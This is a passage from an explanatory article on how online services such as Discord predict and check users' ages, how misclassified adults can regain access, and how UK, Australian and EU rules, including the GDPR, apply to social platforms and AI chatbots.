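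Automatic reassessment helps adults who don't notice the restriction or won't take a check. It works best for new accounts, which Discord leaves unconfirmed until it has more information about them. A 45-year-old who joined last week may look much more like an adult after three months of use, but a 19-year-old who spends all their time in the same gaming servers as 16-year-olds may have to wait much longer to be recognized as one.

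How a service updates age groups also affects both adults and minors. Suppose a service reassessed accounts every month and permanently released from the teen group anyone it once classed as an adult. A minor with an independent 5% chance of being classed as an adult each month would have a 46% chance of release within a year. If later predictions could reverse earlier ones, fewer minors would stay released, but adults could be returned to the teen group.

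Reassessment also means continued profiling. Discord's promise not to read messages limits this profiling, but the servers someone joins can reveal their religion, illness or sexuality. Discord's *Learning from Structure* describes a general method for turning such connections into numerical profiles of users and communities. The post isn't about age, but it shows how much software can learn without reading messages. A service could reduce the profiling by deleting the inputs once it has assigned an age group and, as OpenAI does, by no longer predicting the age of anyone who has proved it.

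Of the options in the table, human review lowers the average harm least because it reaches only the 12 in 100 misclassified adults who start the check and fail. The calculation includes a burden of 20 units for the review, which adults bear whether or not it succeeds. But a disabled adult or someone with a damaged document may have no other way to regain access, so the average understates the value of human review to them.

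On its help page, Discord tells adults in the teen group to retry with a different age-check method. It describes no human review for them, and an appeal only for people it has banned for being below its minimum age. Adults who have tried every method may have to wait for one to become available again. Discord could offer them a live video call in which an agent looks at an ID without saving a copy. This would avoid putting more IDs in a support inbox like the one attackers got into in 2025.

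### What the law requires

The UK has the most specific duty on misclassified adults. Under its Online Safety Act, many services that let users share content and that children are likely to use must run an accessible complaints procedure. The procedure must cover people who can't see content because a child-safety measure got their age wrong. The service must take appropriate action on these complaints, but the Act doesn't require a human to decide every one.

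The Act also requires some services to use age checks that are highly effective at correctly determining whether a user is a child. This applies to pornography and, on services that allow it, to material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Restricting an adult by mistake is an error under that wording too. Ofcom's guidance gives four criteria:

- Technical accuracy means that the method determines age correctly under test conditions.
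- Robustness means that it still works in real conditions, including when users try to get around it.
- Reliability means that it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness means that it avoids or minimises bias and discrimination.

Ofcom doesn't set a minimum percentage for any of its criteria. A service could therefore meet them with a wide age buffer that sends most 19-year-olds to a second check, if the whole process works well enough.

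Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s applies from 10 December 2025, according to the regulator, eSafety. A platform can't comply by collecting government ID or using the country's accredited digital identity services unless it also offers a reasonable alternative. An adult without a passport should therefore have another way to prove their age, although the law doesn't guarantee that they will pass that check. In its guidance, eSafety also expects platforms to offer a fair and accessible way to review mistakes. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates what eSafety will look for when it decides whether a platform took the "reasonable steps" that the law requires.

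The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that services offer more than one method of age assurance, so that they don't exclude people who can't use a particular one. They also recommend giving users a way to complain about a wrong age assessment. Their criteria for assessing methods are accuracy, reliability, robustness, intrusiveness and discrimination. The Digital Services Act is binding, but platforms may comply with it in ways other than those the guidelines describe.

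Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a more general right. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company relies on a contract or on explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An automated selfie check wouldn't satisfy that right by itself, because it replaces one automated decision with another.

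Putting an adult in a teen mode may not be significant enough. Losing violent roleplay for a week probably isn't, but losing access to an account someone needs for work might be. A company could also argue that the decision is easy to reverse, though that argument is weaker for adults who can't pass the check. The GDPR separately lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not a decision is significant. That right seems to cover a wrong age group, though the company can ask for evidence.

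These rules cover AI chatbots unevenly:

| Rule | Status | Does it cover a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| UK complaints and accuracy duties | Binding | Some, including those that let users share content with each other |
| Ofcom's four criteria | Guidance on meeting the duties | The same services, where the Act requires highly effective checks |
| Australia's limit on requiring ID | Binding | Generally not, unless social contact between users is a significant purpose |
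| eSafety's advice on reviews | Guidance | As above |
| European Commission's 2025 guidelines | Guidance | Not clearly, because they cover platforms that spread users' content to the public |
| GDPR rights to contest and correct | Binding | Yes, if it handles personal data covered by the GDPR, though Article 22 applies only to significant decisions |

A misclassified adult who uses a chatbot privately may therefore have weaker rights than one who uses social media, even though the check is the same. This could change in the EU, where the Commission published a proposal called the Kids Act on 17 September 2026. According to Luc Delany, a k-ID spokesperson quoted by Biometric Update, it would require services to adapt to the user's age, with duties on default settings and contact between players. Such duties would give more services a reason to predict age, so they would help misclassified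 adults only if the final law also included a good way to correct errors.

### When services can't rely on prediction

Discord wrote in February that laws in the UK, Australia and Brazil didn't yet let it rely on its own age prediction. A 50-year-old in the UK with a ten-year-old account must therefore complete an age check to open an age-restricted channel, even if the software would have predicted their age with near certainty.

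Suppose 1,000 adults want to open restricted material. If prediction misclassifies 5% of them, 50 need a check. At an average harm of 60.4 units each, the total is about 3,000. If the law requires a check for everyone and adults complete it at the same rate, the total is 60,400, or 20 times as much. The true difference is probably smaller, because people who want something specific may be more willing to finish a check. But fewer than three in ten of the users Discord prompted in these countries completed one, though some of those users were minors, who had good reason to stop.

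Checking everyone can protect more minors than checking only the people predicted to be minors. If prediction missed 12% of minors and 10% of the rest later passed a check, about 21% would get through, compared with 10% if everyone took the same check. With the earlier value of 400 for protecting a minor, the extra protection would justify the extra harm to adults only if at least about 1.3 minors tried to open the material for every adult who did. That ratio would be lower if the material were more harmful or the check were easier for adults.

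Discord's description of the law is also its own interpretation. Ofcom's list of methods that could be highly effective doesn't include predicting age from account activity, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a service could try to show that its software meets Ofcom's four criteria. In Australia, eSafety's guidance on the under-16 rule accepts age inference as one possible method. But eSafety's initial assessment in November 2025 was that the rule didn't apply to Discord, whose age checks there are for access to material for over-18s.

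Discord has an interest in the outcome, because prediction is cheaper for it and puts off fewer users. Vishnevskiy wrote that the global launch was meant to get ahead of laws that might require something less private. Regulators have good reason to hesitate while Discord describes the accuracy of its predictions only in general terms. They could let a service rely on prediction if an independent audit showed how often it misclassified adults and minors near the age limit. They could then require an age check only for accounts the service couldn't classify with enough confidence.
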